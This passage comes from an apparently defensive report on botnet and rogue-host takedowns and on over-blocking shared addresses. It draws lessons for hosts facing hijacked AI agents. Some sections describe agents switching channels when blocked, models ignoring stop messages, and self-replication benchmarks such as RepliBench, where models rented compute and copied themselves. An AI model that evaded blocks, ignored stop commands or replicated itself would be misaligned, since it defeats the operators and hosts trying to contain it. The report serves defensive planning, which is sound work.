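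The next big closure, in June 2009, did hurt lawful customers. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, sued Pricewert, a host that traded as 3FN. In its *Preliminary Injunction* (2009), the US District Court for the Northern District of California found that 3FN had probably broken the federal ban on unfair business practices by recruiting criminal customers, hosting their material and helping to run botnets. On 2 June, without hearing from 3FN, the court ordered data centres to disconnect 3FN's servers and ordered upstream networks to suspend its addresses.

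Within three days, two outsiders had written to the court about the harm to them, and the judge told the FTC to propose a remedy. By 15 June, more than 20 of 3FN's customers had asked for their data, and one said it was losing thousands of dollars a day. The court suspected that others hadn't come forward, perhaps because of language barriers. Thirteen days after the disconnection, its *Order Appointing Temporary Receiver* (2009) put an outside firm, the receiver, in charge of returning data. Customers had to pay for the copying and certify that the data was theirs, that they had no backup and that they knew of nothing harmful in it. If the receiver found malware or other illegal material on the same server, it had to stop work there and, where the law allowed, hand the machine to the police. So an honest customer who shared a server with a criminal could wait much longer.

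The benefit was smaller than at McColo. Spam fell by 30% and then climbed by 14%, according to Google figures in eWeek's *Google* (2009). The closure was meant to hit Cutwail, then the largest spam botnet. The security company MessageLabs said in InternetNews' *Botnet Blight* that Cutwail recovered after a few hours because spammers had learned to keep backup command channels. Spamhaus (2009) measured a slower return, with one branch of Cutwail back to about a quarter of its former volume after a week, apparently through new command servers at other providers. Virus Bulletin's *Take-down of rogue ISP sees temporary drop in spam levels* (2009) reports that spam fell by 38% when another host linked to Cutwail, Real Host in Latvia, went offline that August, but recovered in three days.

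In 2010, the court permanently closed 3FN, a company the FTC had accused of colluding with criminals, and ordered it to pay $1.08 million (FTC, 2010). But most of its criminal customers' botnets could move elsewhere.

### Coreflood and Emotet: commands to infected machines

Coreflood was malware that stole banking details. In April 2011, a federal court in Connecticut let the FBI take over 29 domain names that the botnet used and point them to a substitute server (Krebs on Security, 2011). When an infected computer in the United States contacted the server, the server sent a command to stop the malware. WeLiveSecurity's *Coreflood dries up* (2011) explains that the command worked for only one session, so the server had to repeat it whenever the malware started again. The government promised to use only the address, network port and time from the data the computers sent.

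The Justice Department's *Coordinated Law Enforcement Action Leads to Massive Reduction in Size* (2011) reported that the Coreflood botnet had shrunk by nearly 90% in the United States. The figure is based on the malware's calls to the server, which fell from about 800,000 on 13 April to under 100,000 on 22 April, according to eWeek's *Microsoft, FBI Reprogram Botnet to Remove Coreflood Permanently*. An infected computer calls each time it restarts, so the number of calls doesn't show how many computers were infected. According to the department, calls fell because the stopped malware could no longer update itself to evade antivirus software, and because victims cleaned their machines after the FBI and internet providers warned them. At one hospital network, 2,000 of 14,000 computers were infected. Because the malware had stopped, staff could repair them without rushing to prevent further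 theft.

The FBI was more cautious about removal. It sent about 19,000 removal commands, only to computers belonging to 24 organisations and other victims that had agreed in writing, and none reported side effects. In June it asked to switch off the substitute server, because monitoring it took a lot of staff time and the decline had levelled off. The malware would then run again on computers still infected, but its operators could not reach them through the seized domains.

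Emotet was a botnet that installed other criminals' malware for a fee. In January 2021, police in several countries gained access to its servers and replaced the malware there with a file of their own. Infected computers downloaded the file during a routine update and stopped contacting the criminals. The Justice Department's *Emotet Botnet Disrupted in International Cyber Operation* lists about 1.6 million IP addresses of computers that appeared to have been infected in the preceding ten months. The file did not remove ransomware or other malware that Emotet had already installed.

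German police set the file to delete Emotet three months later, on 25 April. SearchSecurity's *Remaining Emotet infections uninstalled by German police* reports that they said they wanted time to collect evidence and identify victims, who could then clean their computers fully. Nobody asked each owner for consent, and the article notes unease about the legal consequences of pushing code to victims' machines. The FBI's affidavit stresses that foreign police, not the FBI, had replaced the file.

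Hosting providers had a smaller part in this operation. Emotet had spread from hijacked web servers whose owners mostly seemed unaware of it. The FBI told more than 20 US hosting providers about some 45 compromised addresses on their networks, so the providers could deal with individual servers.

Emotet returned almost ten months after the January operation, according to The Record's *Emotet botnet returns after law enforcement mass-uninstall operation*. It had help from Trickbot, another botnet that had survived a takedown. Ladutska, Trafimchuk and colleagues (2021), of the security company Check Point, found that Trickbot had lost 94% of its core servers in October 2020 but was the most common malware in three months of 2021. Trickbot then began installing Emotet on computers it had already infected, so Emotet's operators could build a new network even though the police had cleaned the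 machines in the old one.

### Microsoft and No-IP: seizing a provider's domains

No-IP provides dynamic DNS, which gives a fixed name to a computer whose internet address keeps changing. People use it to reach security cameras, office computers and small servers on home connections. Each customer picks a hostname under one of No-IP's domains, so many customers share each domain.

Attackers used the same service to communicate with computers infected by two malware families, Bladabindi and Jenxcus. On 19 June 2014, Microsoft asked a federal court in Nevada for control of 23 No-IP domains, without telling No-IP. The court agreed on 26 June. Microsoft was supposed to block only the malicious hostnames and answer all other requests normally (Ullrich, 2014, *Microsoft No-IP Takedown*). No-IP's chief executive learned of the case at 7 a.m. on 30 June, when someone brought the court order to his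 family home.

The filtering failed that day. No-IP's *Details on Microsoft Takeover* (2014) attributes the failure to misconfigured servers that could not answer the usual billions of requests a day. Microsoft admitted a technical error and said it had restored all service by 6 a.m. Pacific time on 1 July, but Dark Reading reports that No-IP was still receiving complaints later that day. Microsoft returned 22 of the domains on 2 July and the last on 3 July. *No-IP Domain System Users Return Online After Microsoft Takedown* (Lemos, 2014) reports that some users were offline for nearly a week, though No-IP expected everyone to be back by 4 July.

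Reports of the damage give very different numbers, mainly because they count different things.

| Figure | What it counts | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| 7.4 million | Times Microsoft detected the two malware families in a year | Microsoft |
| 18,400 | Hostnames that Microsoft told the court the malware used | Microsoft |
| About 2,000 | Hostnames on that list still active when the seizure began | No-IP |
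| 4 million | Hostnames offline, as estimated on the first day | No-IP |
| Nearly 5 million | Hostnames offline, as stated after the settlement | No-IP |
| 1.8 million | Customers who lost service | No-IP |

The first-day estimate comes from Krebs on Security (2014) and the customer count from No-IP (2014). A customer can have several hostnames, which explains most of the gap between 1.8 million customers and 5 million hostnames. However, an earlier No-IP post had used 1.8 million for websites and devices. All the outage figures originated with No-IP, the company harmed, and Microsoft gave none of its own.

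If targeting the 18,400 hostnames on Microsoft's list took 5 million offline, 99.6% of those taken offline were not on the list, a figure the digital rights group EFF also gives. If only 2,000 on the list were still active, about 2,500 hostnames went down for each active one. One customer lost access to the cameras he used to watch over his ageing father. A student's newly published phone app stopped working and got bad reviews.

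Microsoft argued that No-IP had let the abuse continue. Boscovich, a lawyer in its Digital Crimes Unit, wrote that security researchers had repeatedly reported misuse of No-IP's domains and that the company had done too little. He added that when these malware families used a dynamic DNS provider, it was No-IP 93% of the time. That figure measures how much the attackers relied on No-IP, not how many of its customers were attackers. An analysis that Lemos cites found that only 4% of dynamic DNS domains were malicious.

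No-IP replied that Microsoft had never contacted its abuse desk, and that the desk answered reports within 24 hours and would have disabled the hostnames. Dmitri Alperovitch, co-founder of the security company CrowdStrike, also described No-IP as very responsive. Microsoft had told the court that a warning would let the attackers move. EFF argued that this justified secrecy toward the attackers, but not toward No-IP. The argument for secrecy was much stronger at 3FN, where the FTC had evidence that the host itself was working with criminals.

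Researchers at Kaspersky, a security company, estimated in Securelist's *Microsoft seizes 22 NO-IP domains* that the seizure affected "in some form" at least 25% of the advanced hacking groups they tracked. This could mean anything from losing one hostname to losing control of an operation. Kaspersky expected the groups to switch to hacked websites and numeric addresses. The seizure also took two hostnames that Kaspersky had turned into sinkholes and was using to warn victims. Brian Honan, who led Ireland's computer emergency team, warned of this kind of interference in Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft Error Plunged No-IP Punters Into Darkness*, and thought that redirecting everyone's traffic might have infringed the privacy of lawful customers.

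The companies settled on 9 July. Microsoft accepted that No-IP had not been knowingly involved, and the two agreed to disable the malicious hostnames permanently. In their joint statement, they said Microsoft had found malware that escaped No-IP's detection, so the complaint had some basis. They did not mention compensation for customers.

A request to No-IP would probably have achieved most of this within a day or two, and Microsoft could still have gone to court if No-IP had refused. Instead, Microsoft took over 23 domains at once. Anyone who has to redirect domains should first test the redirection on one small domain at full traffic.

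### Takedowns in 2025 and 2026

The best recent measurements come from *Assessing the Aftermath* (2025), which studied an international campaign against websites that sell floods of traffic to anyone who wants to knock a server offline. The campaign began seizing the sites' domains in December 2022. More than half of the sites seized in the first wave came back, typically within a day, but they had lost 80% to 90% of their visitors. Attacks worldwide fell by 20% to 40% for six weeks at most, and a second wave of seizures had little effect. A service that returns almost immediately can still lose business because its customers have to find it again, but this does not apply to an agent, which has no customers.

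Sality shows how hard a takedown is when a botnet has no central server. Its bots passed instructions directly to one another, and *Dogged Russia-based botnet dismantled after 23-year run* (Kapko, 2026) attributes its 23-year survival to that design. At its peak it had up to a million machines (The Brussels Times, *Years-long Europol-backed effort dismantles global botnet controlling 1m devices*, 2026). On 31 August 2026, authorities in four countries, working with CrowdStrike and the nonprofit Shadowserver Foundation, used the bots' own network to cut more than 15,000 computers off from the operators. CrowdStrike called it the most complex botnet takeover it had carried out (Martin, *Sality, one of the longest-running botnets, finally gets disrupted*, 2026). It is too early to know whether Sality will return.

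Other recent operations dealt with individual hijacked machines. In June 2026, Europol and national police froze servers behind three malware services and cleaned infected websites, according to Fadilpašić (2026) in *'27 million stolen login credentials have been recovered'*. In November, US authorities removed the Gootloader malware from more than 100 servers and seized domains connected with it, according to Phillips (2026) in *Justice Department strips malware blamed for US cyberattacks*. They blamed Gootloader for ransomware attacks on at least 44 American victims. Cleaning a hijacked website, unlike disconnecting the host, lets the website's owner stay online.

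These operations were much narrower than those against 3FN and No-IP, but they don't establish a steady trend toward narrower takedowns. The Coreflood operation was just as selective in 2011, three years before No-IP. Broader actions also continue, such as the FBI and Google's takedown of an entire proxy network, NetNut, in July 2026, according to *FBI, Google Take Down NetNut Proxy Network Used by Cyber Threat Actors* (Poireault, 2026). Authorities usually announce how many machines they freed but seldom how many innocent users they interrupted, so there is no good way to measure whether collateral damage has fallen.

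### What carries over to agents

A spam bot that loses its command server mostly waits, as the bots controlled through McColo did. An agent can look for another route, and the July agents switched channels whenever Hugging Face blocked one. If a provider closes only one channel, the agent's recovery will probably be closer to Cutwail's, which took hours, than to McColo's, which took four months.

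Many agents depend on a company's model, which is a weakness Sality didn't have. A host can block one workload's connection to that model. This is the closest a host can come to disconnecting a command server, and it affects only one customer.

Stop commands are likely to work less well on AI agents than they did on Coreflood. Every copy of Coreflood reacted to the command in the same way, so the FBI could test it beforehand. An agent's model processes a stop message as more text and may not follow it, especially if an attacker has told it to expect such messages. Pausing the workload from outside is more reliable because it works whether or not the agent complies.

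Sinkholes are more promising. If a provider takes over an address or file that compromised agents check for instructions, it can see which workloads keep checking and warn their owners. The Coreflood limits would suit this well, since the provider needs only the address, port and time of each connection to find the customer. It should not read the messages without separate authority.

### Whether an agent can find a new host

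An agent that loses its server can return if it gets another machine, a copy of its files and access to a model. The UK AI Security Institute tested such abilities in *RepliBench* (2025), a set of 86 tasks in 20 groups. The tasks covered getting money and computing power, copying a model's files out of a protected system, installing the copy elsewhere and keeping it running.

The best of five models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a success rate above 50% in 15 of the 20 groups of tasks when it got ten attempts at each task, and in nine groups on the hardest versions. Models could rent machines from cloud providers and start programs on them, but they struggled to pass identity checks and to set up agents that would survive for long. The institute concluded that the models did not yet pose a credible threat of copying themselves without help.

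The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* from December 2025 found that success on its self-replication tests had risen from about 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. The institute still thought a real attempt was unlikely to succeed.

Both results are now old, and they cover a harder problem than most hijacked agents face, because an agent that calls a company's model over the network doesn't have to steal the model's files. It can run with a small server, a copy of its notes and a working API key, which it may already have stolen.

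Evidence from 2026 suggests that agents can also operate without renting anything. The July agents took over a stranger's container, and Guan and colleagues' experimental worm ran its model on the machines it broke into, though only on a deliberately vulnerable network. A host that shuts down one workload therefore shouldn't assume the agent is gone. The host should watch for the same credentials, files and destinations in its other accounts, and tell the companies whose keys the agent held.

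### Identity checks on cloud customers

Providers could make it harder for attackers to return by checking who their customers are. In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud infrastructure providers and their foreign resellers to verify the identity of foreign customers. Providers would have had to collect details such as names, addresses, payment methods and contact information, and to report foreign customers who trained large AI models that attackers could misuse.

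The proposal rested on two presidential orders. President Trump revoked one, the 2023 order on AI, in January 2025, which undermined the part about reporting AI training. The other, a 2021 order on foreign misuse of American cloud services, was the basis for the identity checks. The department had not issued a final rule by mid-2025, and one may still not be in force.

Identity checks would mainly hinder attackers who open accounts in their own or invented names, and agents that try to rent servers by themselves. They would also help a provider recognise a customer it had already expelled. *RepliBench* found that models struggled with identity checks in early 2025, but models may find them easier now. A person can also pass the check for the agent, or the agent can use a stolen identity.

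Identity checks would not stop anyone from using someone else's account. The customers whose accounts and keys the July agents used could all have passed one. An attacker could also choose a host in a country that doesn't require the checks. The checks would delay honest customers and leave providers holding more personal data that could be stolen.

A provider can get much of the benefit of identity checks without checking everyone. It could let new customers rent one or two small servers immediately and ask for proof of identity before they start dozens of machines, or when their account shares a payment card or login key with one the provider recently closed. Such a link can be innocent, as Raisup found when DigitalOcean held a shared login key against it, so the provider should treat it as a reason to ask for identification, not as proof of abuse.

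## Over-blocking of shared addresses, domains and servers

Over-blocking means blocking an internet address, domain or physical server that innocent parties share with the target. When Microsoft took over No-IP's domains, for example, it cut off customers who only shared a domain with attackers. The best-documented cases come from disputes over copyright and illegal content, in which authorities ordered internet providers to block websites.

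### How one address serves thousands of sites

An internet address tells the network where to deliver data, but it doesn't identify who is using the address. When someone opens a website, their browser looks up the site's name in the domain name system (DNS), the internet's directory, and gets an address. It connects to that address and names the site it wants in a field called Server Name Indication (SNI). The server uses that name to pick the right site, so thousands of sites can share one address.

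If 2,000 sites share an address and one is hostile, blocking the address also blocks the other 1,999, so 99.95% of the blocked sites are harmless. If 20 were hostile, 99% of the blocked sites would still be harmless.

The total harm also depends on how long the block lasts. A two-hour block affects the 1,999 innocent sites for a total of about 4,000 site-hours. Blocking an address with only 11 innocent sites for 180 days affects them for about 47,500 site-hours, almost 12 times as much.

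Many addresses serve far more than 2,000 sites. Habib, Singanamalla and colleagues found in *On IP Addresses as Identifiers of Internet Users and Services* that only 0.2% of .com, .net and .org domains had an address to themselves in February 2025. One address belonging to Squarespace, a website builder, served almost 9.8 million live domains. One of the four researchers works for Cloudflare, which opposes address blocking, and another used to work there, but the domain figures come from a public archive of DNS records.

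Even so, 16% of the addresses serving these domains served only one, and the median Squarespace address served three. Blocking a random address may therefore hurt few sites or none, but blocking one of the most crowded addresses can hurt millions.

Network address translation (NAT) also lets many devices or workloads send traffic from one public address. Richter (2026) found in *Detecting and Characterizing Massively Shared IP Addresses* that less than 2% of active addresses carried over 40% of the traffic at a large content delivery network. Some of the heavily shared addresses belonged to proxy services on cloud networks.

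If a host routes traffic from 300 customers' sandboxes through one shared address and an agent in one of them attacks a school, the school may have to block all 300. Each sandbox has its own internal address, so the host can identify the attacker and stop it without blocking the others.

### How precise each kind of block is

| What to block | What the block stops | Who else it hits | Who can apply it |
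|---|---|---|---|
| Full web address | One page or file | Other users of that page | The host, or a relay that decrypts the request |
| Account | Everything the customer runs at that host | Users of the customer's other applications | The host |
| Domain | Every site and page under that name | Others with names under the same domain | Domain registries, DNS operators, sometimes internet providers |
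| Internet address | Every site, mail server and program there | Everyone who shares the address | Any network the traffic crosses |
| Range of addresses | Everything on neighbouring addresses too | Often hundreds of customers or more | Any network the traffic crosses |
| Whole network | Everything the host connects to the internet | All the host's customers | Any network the traffic crosses |

Outsiders usually can't use the two most precise methods. An internet provider can see the address its customer contacts and usually the site's name, but encryption hides which page the customer opens. A newer technique, Encrypted Client Hello (ECH), also hides the name. Blocking a name in DNS doesn't stop a program that connects directly to a numeric address, as many attack tools do.

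The host can block one file or account without affecting other customers who share the address. If an agent is hijacked, the host can usually act even more narrowly by quarantining one workload or credential.

### Blackholing an address under attack

Sometimes a network has to make an address unreachable to protect everyone else. Suppose an attacker sends 40 gigabits of traffic a second to one address, and the host's connection to the internet can carry only 10. The connection fills up, and all the customers behind it lose service.

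When an attacker floods an address with traffic, the host can ask the larger network that connects it to the internet to discard all traffic to that address. This is called blackholing, and the host usually does it automatically by sending a routing message for the single address with a marker that means "drop". The connection clears and customers on other addresses recover, but visitors can no longer reach the target, which is usually what the attacker wanted. If 2,000 sites share the target's address, they all go offline even if the attacker was after only one.

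The host can move the uninvolved sites to another address and update DNS. Visitors' devices may keep using the old address until their saved copy of the DNS record expires, which can take from minutes to a day, depending on the expiry time the host set earlier. The host can also pay a protection service to separate the flood from ordinary visits.

Networks can also drop traffic by its source address. This keeps the victim online but blocks every tenant who shares the attacker's address, and it fails if the attacker forges the source address. If the flood comes from a compromised agent, the agent's host can do much better by stopping the flood at the workload, so the victim's network doesn't have to blackhole anyone.

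### Pennsylvania and Austria

A 2002 Pennsylvania law required internet providers to block child sexual abuse material that the state attorney general identified, and set no time limit on the blocks. The attorney general's office worked mostly through informal notices to providers and obtained only one court order, according to the federal ruling on the law, *Center for Democracy & Technology v. Pappert* (DuBois, 2004). Providers generally responded by blocking IP addresses or domain names.

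Pennsylvania targeted fewer than 400 sites. Its law also blocked more than one million lawful ones, according to *Federal Court Strikes Down Pennsylvania Law* (2004), a statement by the ACLU, one of the groups that sued.

*Using technology to prevent the distribution of child pornography* (Berkeley Technology Law Journal, 2015) recounts the state's argument that the providers had caused the over-blocking by choosing crude methods. The court rejected this defence in September 2004 and struck the law down as unconstitutional. It concluded that, with the technology of the time, providers could not comply without blocking a great deal of lawful speech.

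Nobody in the case defended the material. In *The Pennsylvania ISP Liability Law*, CDT, the digital rights group that led the lawsuit, supported full enforcement of the existing criminal laws. It objected that blocking hid the material from Pennsylvanians while the abuse continued elsewhere, and warned that more orders could overload providers' routers and cause wider failures.

In summer 2022, a court order required Austrian internet providers to block a list of pirate sites and several Cloudflare addresses. Thousands of unrelated websites became inaccessible, according to Habib and colleagues. Van der Sar also describes the episode in *Growing IP Address Sharing Raises Collateral Damage Risks for Pirate Site Blocking*, but neither account states how long the outage lasted or mentions a later ruling on whether the order was proportionate.

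### Italy's Piracy Shield

Under Italy's Piracy Shield, rights holders report IP addresses and domains that carry pirated live broadcasts, and internet providers must block them within 30 minutes. The communications regulator, AGCOM, runs the system under a 2023 law. The deadline is short because a football broadcast loses most of its value when the match ends.

AGCOM has refused to publish the list of blocked addresses. *Live-Event Blocking at Scale*, by Prado, Sommese and colleagues, used a leaked copy and checked entries by hand against official lookup tools. In June 2025 the system was blocking 10,918 addresses and 18,849 domains. The researchers found that these blocks also made 6,712 other domains completely unreachable and partly affected another 402. They confirmed that more than 500 of these were active websites unrelated to streaming.

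That is a small number for nearly 11,000 blocked addresses, though the researchers consider it a lower bound. But the affected domains were typically unreachable for months, and many owners found out only when users complained or emails from Italy failed to arrive. Because blocks rarely expire, an address can still be blocked after a pirate gives it up and someone else rents it. This is especially likely in leased ranges, which accounted for about a quarter of the blocked addresses.

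Piracy Shield also blocked addresses of services that protect websites from floods of traffic. A site that moved to one of these services during an attack could therefore become unreachable from Italy. Meanwhile, many pirates moved to new addresses or to IPv6, where the system blocked almost nothing.

The regulator has kept expanding the system. By October 2026, it had imposed more than 121,000 domain blocks and 20,000 address blocks since the law took effect, according to Zazoom's *Piracy Shield come è cambiata la lotta alla pirateria online in Italia* (2026). AGCOM also fined Cloudflare €14 million for not carrying out blocking orders. In July, an administrative court in Rome rejected Cloudflare's challenges to both the fine and the system.

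Italy's second-division football league welcomed the ruling as protection for the sport's broadcasting rights, according to Cundò's *Piracy Shield, il TAR Lazio conferma la legittimità del sistema* (2026). Cloudflare said it would appeal. The company objects that private parties can block lawful content without meaningful checks or a right of appeal, according to Radiocor's *Piracy Shield*. One AGCOM commissioner, Elisa Giomi, has publicly disputed that the system makes no mistakes and cast the only vote against the fine, according to everyeye.it's *Non è vero che non sbaglia*.

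### Spain's match-day blocks

Spain's blocks are much shorter than Italy's but affect far more sites at once. In December 2024, LaLiga, the country's top football league, and a broadcasting company from the Telefónica group obtained an order from a commercial court in Barcelona requiring internet providers to block addresses linked to pirate streams during matches. The blocks began in February 2025, and LaLiga's president said in March that they covered about 3,000 addresses each weekend.

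*Collateral Damage of IP-Based Blocking During LALIGA Football Streaming in Spain*, a study by OONI, a nonprofit that measures internet censorship, covers January to June 2026. OONI counted an address as blocked if, within an hour, more than 90% of connection attempts from a Spanish network failed while over 99% of those from Germany succeeded. It then looked up which of 9.2 million popular domains used each blocked address.

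OONI found 554,507 affected domains, about 6% of those it checked. They included the sites of Amnesty International, the Australian Senate and Australia's register for people who want to be barred from gambling. The total also included the pirate sites themselves.

A few blocked addresses accounted for most of the affected domains. In many of the hours OONI measured, networks were blocking only 4 to 20 addresses but cut off more than 400,000 domains. Over 90% of the affected domains used Cloudflare's main network. A single Squarespace address accounted for another 18,592. Amazon had more than half of the blocked addresses but only 2% of the affected domains, because it more often gives customers their own addresses.

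Most networks started blocking shortly before a match and stopped soon after it, but the blocks return with almost every round of matches, so the lost time adds up. *LaLiga bloquea durante 115 horas un negocio en Alicante* (Bustos, 2026) reported in October that a consultant had been unable to reach his business online for 115 hours. That figure may be a total over many matches.

LaLiga's case for blocking is mainly financial. It estimates that illegal broadcasts cost Spanish clubs €600–700 million a year. It has described its blocks as "focused, precise, and without collateral impact on legitimate services", and it disputes OONI's methods. Cloudflare partly sponsored the study, and OONI inferred which sites were down from the blocked addresses instead of trying to open each one. Still, OONI's data and methods are public, and the claim of no collateral impact is hard to believe. Van der Sar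 reported in *Movistar Blocks Its Own Support Forum Under LaLiga Anti-Piracy Order* that, one Saturday in November 2026, the blocks made the customer support forum of Movistar, Telefónica's own internet provider, unreachable.

LaLiga also cited Encrypted Client Hello (ECH) in court as an obstacle to blocking by domain name. A 2023 discussion paper from the EU's intellectual property office accepted that address blocking may be the only practical option when a host won't cooperate or a streaming server has no domain name. But the same paper, as OONI summarises it, advised excluding addresses known to be used for shared hosting. Spain limits blocks to the duration of the event, as the paper advised, but does not exclude shared addresses.

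Challenges to the blocks have failed so far:

- In March 2025, the Barcelona court refused to annul its order at the request of Cloudflare and RootedCON, a Spanish cybersecurity association.
- In October 2025, a parliamentary committee rejected a non-binding proposal to end address blocking.
- On 27 November 2026, the Constitutional Court declined to hear RootedCON's appeal.

The last decision did not settle whether the blocks are lawful. Spain's Constitutional Court found that the appeal lacked the special constitutional significance Spanish law requires and did not consider its merits (Van der Sar, *Spain's Constitutional Court Won't Hear Challenge to LaLiga's Piracy IP Blocks*). ADSLZone's *El Constitucional se pronuncia sobre los bloqueos de LaLiga* (2026) reports that the court declined to hear Cloudflare's appeal in the same way. Bustos (2026), in *El Gobierno y el Poder Judicial se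 lavan las manos*, reports that the blocks continue and that neither the government nor the judiciary accepts responsibility for the harm to third parties.

### Which lessons apply to an active attack

These disputes concerned copyright or unlawful content, and the internet providers that did the blocking had no control over the servers. A host with a compromised agent on its own machines has more precise tools and should rarely need to block a shared address.

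When a customer's agent sends stolen files to another company, the host is in much the same position as the Spanish internet providers. If the destination is a Cloudflare address and the host blocks it for its whole network, every customer loses access to thousands of sites. Blocking the address only for the suspect workload protects the victim just as well, unless other agents are using the same destination.

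The European advice on shared addresses applies directly to attacks. A host can list in advance its own shared addresses and those of the large content delivery networks, and require a person to approve any block on them.

Time limits are also worth copying, but an attack, unlike a match, has no scheduled end. The host could instead let each block expire after an hour or two unless someone confirms it, as with automatic suspensions. This would avoid the problem in Italy, where a block can remain for months after the target stops using the address.

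Keeping the list of blocks secret is easier to justify during an attack, because the attacker could use a public list to find routes that still work. But that doesn't justify withholding notice from other customers who share a blocked address, since the host can tell them that it is blocked, and until when, without naming the target.

An attack can also justify a broader block than piracy does, because the harm may be impossible to undo. Losing viewers to piracy during one match costs a league money, but nobody can take back stolen medical records. If no narrower step is available, taking 1,999 sites offline for ten minutes might be reasonable to stop such a theft.

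The court rulings are less useful as guidance. The Pennsylvania case was decided on free speech and a state's powers, while most hosts are private companies acting under contracts. But the case does show that someone who demands a block can't necessarily blame over-blocking on those who carry out the demand.

Compensation is mostly missing from these schemes. Two bills introduced in the US Congress in September 2026 would allow courts to order site blocking, and Van der Sar reports that one would give wrongly blocked sites up to $250,000 if the rights holder caused the error. The other would let them ask the court to change the order but offers no money. A host that compensated customers for its own mistakes, for example through automatic refunds, would have a financial reason to choose narrower blocks.

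### Seizing shared servers

Seizing a server can do more harm than blocking an address, because customers lose their data as well as their visitors. In June 2011, FBI agents raided a data centre in Virginia where DigitalOne, a Swiss hosting company, rented space, and removed three enclosures that each held many servers. DigitalOne's chief executive said the agents were interested in one customer but had taken servers used by dozens.

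The bookmarking services Pinboard and Instapaper lost servers, and a group of property and restaurant blogs run by Curbed went offline. DigitalOne's chief executive told customers that he could not check whether their machines were among those taken. The company's website and support system were also down, so customers had trouble getting help.

A similar seizure could affect more people today, because one physical machine can hold dozens of virtual servers and thousands of containers. But virtual servers also make seizure less necessary, because the host can pause the suspect's server and give investigators an exact copy of its disk and memory while the other tenants' servers keep running. To do this quickly, the host needs an up-to-date record of which customer is on which machine, and it should keep that record and its support system away from those machines.

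### When outsiders block the whole host

Fear of over-blocking can make a host too slow to act, which also hurts its innocent customers. If the host leaves an attacker online, the attacker's address will probably end up on reputation blocklists, which mail systems, companies and internet providers all check.

A blocklist operator can't see which customer is responsible. If the attacker keeps moving to new addresses at the same host, the operator may list the whole range. If an agent has used 10 addresses in a range of 256, listing the range stops it from using the other 246, but also blocks everyone who shares them. UCEPROTECT, a long-running blocklist service, has published separate lists for single addresses, ranges and whole provider networks, and its customers choose how broadly to block.

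Blocklisting a range of addresses also puts pressure on the host, because its innocent customers will complain or leave. This can work. The Dutch host in Bijmans and colleagues' study responded mainly to blocklists and other threats to its business. But the listing also harms the innocent customers, who may not know why their mail isn't arriving.

Regulators may add to the pressure. Rossi's *Pirateria online, l'UE valuta la stretta sugli hosting* (2026) reported in July that the European Commission was studying anti-piracy measures aimed at hosting providers and whole networks, including blacklists and rapid removal.

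### Innocent users on blocklisted addresses

Ramanathan, Hossain and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying the Impact of Blocklisting in the Age of Address Reuse*, looked for innocent users on 151 public blocklists over 83 days. They identified shared addresses by contacting users of the BitTorrent file-sharing network and checking whether several were active behind one address at the same time. They identified addresses that pass from one user to another using logs from about 15,700 measurement devices, mostly in people's homes. Only 4% of the devices changed address at least about once a day, and the researchers treated the small ranges around those devices' addresses as frequently reassigned.

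About 60% of the lists contained at least one address used by more than one person, and 53% contained at least one that was frequently reassigned. But of the 2.2 million listed addresses, the researchers identified only 29,700 as shared and 22,700 as frequently reassigned, a little over 1% each. They found only two users for most of the shared addresses, and the most they found for any address was 78.

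The true numbers are probably much higher, because the first method counted only BitTorrent users and the second covered mainly Europe and North America. The study is also more informative about home connections than about hosting.

Blocklists removed 60% of the shared addresses and 77.5% of the reassigned ones within two days, but some stayed listed for all 44 days of the longer observation period. Even a two-day listing may block the wrong person if the address is reassigned daily.

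The researchers also surveyed 65 network operators and found that 85% used blocklists and 59% used them to block traffic without further checks. The researchers suggest matching the response to the threat. During a traffic flood, an operator may have to block every listed address, but a mail server can temporarily refuse a message from a shared address and accept it when the sender tries again. This helps filter out spam because ordinary mail servers retry and much spam software doesn't.

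*The Web is Still Small After More Than a Decade* (2020) concluded that the best blocklists cause minimal collateral damage. The study checked how many domains used the addresses on several blocklists. The most carefully curated list, which draws on Spamhaus and another security group, had the largest share of addresses that hosted only one domain.

This fits Habib and colleagues' results because the two studies count different things. Most entries on a good list may each affect one site, but one mistaken entry for a crowded address affects millions. A list's operator can therefore prevent much of the potential harm by checking the few most crowded addresses before adding them.

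### The 2025 guidance on crime-friendly hosts

Some hosts deliberately ignore complaints and sell that to criminals, who call it "bulletproof" hosting. CISA's *Bulletproof Defense* (2025), guidance from the US cybersecurity agency and partners in five other countries, advises internet providers and companies on how to block these hosts without unduly affecting lawful traffic.

The guidance warns against automatically blocking a whole network. Bulletproof hosts often rent equipment from legitimate providers that are unaware of the hosts' activities, and they spread it over several networks so that it forms only a small part of each. Blocking an entire network would then affect mostly lawful customers. It also might not stop the criminals, who can register a new network number within two to five business days and move their addresses to it.

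CISA and its partners instead recommend keeping a list of addresses, ranges and networks that are malicious with high confidence, and weighing the effect on lawful traffic before choosing how broadly to filter each one. They also recommend several safeguards:

- Record when and why each filter began.
- Review the list regularly and remove addresses that have passed to legitimate users.
- Exempt expected traffic from content delivery networks, which can resemble an attacker's habit of changing addresses rapidly.
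- Tell customers about the filters, and consider letting them opt out.
- Give people a quick way to ask whether they are blocked, and why, and to request a correction.

If a host doesn't respond, the guidance suggests that internet providers agree to block all its malicious ranges for a fixed period, such as 90 days. They would then ask the host, or the network that connects it, to confirm that the abusive customers are gone, and repeat the block if nothing has changed.

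A ninety-day block suits hosts that have repeatedly ignored complaints, but it would be far too long for customers who share an honest host with one hijacked agent. The guidance doesn't set a fixed length. It also sets no limit on acceptable harm to lawful traffic, so two careful providers could make opposite decisions about the same address range.

An honest host could still have its addresses blocked if one of its resellers turns out to be bulletproof. It can reduce that risk by verifying resellers' identities, as the guidance recommends, and by giving each reseller a separate range of addresses, so that outsiders can block one reseller without blocking everyone else. When the host removes an abusive customer, it should tell blocklist operators and keep the customer's address out of use until the major lists have dropped it. Otherwise, the next customer to get that address would be blocked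 too.

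## Choosing how fast and how broadly to act

CISA's guidance leaves each provider to judge how much harm to lawful traffic is acceptable. Providers can judge this more consistently if they estimate how much harm each possible step would prevent and how much it would cause.

### A formula for comparing steps

net benefit = p·e·H − (1 − m)·c − b

- p is the chance that the workload is hostile.
- e is the share of the harm that the step would stop.
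- H is the harm a hostile workload would do before a person reviewed the case.
- m is the chance that the account holder is the attacker.
- c is what the step costs an honest owner.
- b is what it costs bystanders.

The formula multiplies c by 1 − m to exclude a fraudster's losses. An honest owner bears c whether the alarm is false or someone has hijacked the agent. Bystanders bear b even when the suspicion is right, so that term isn't multiplied by a probability.

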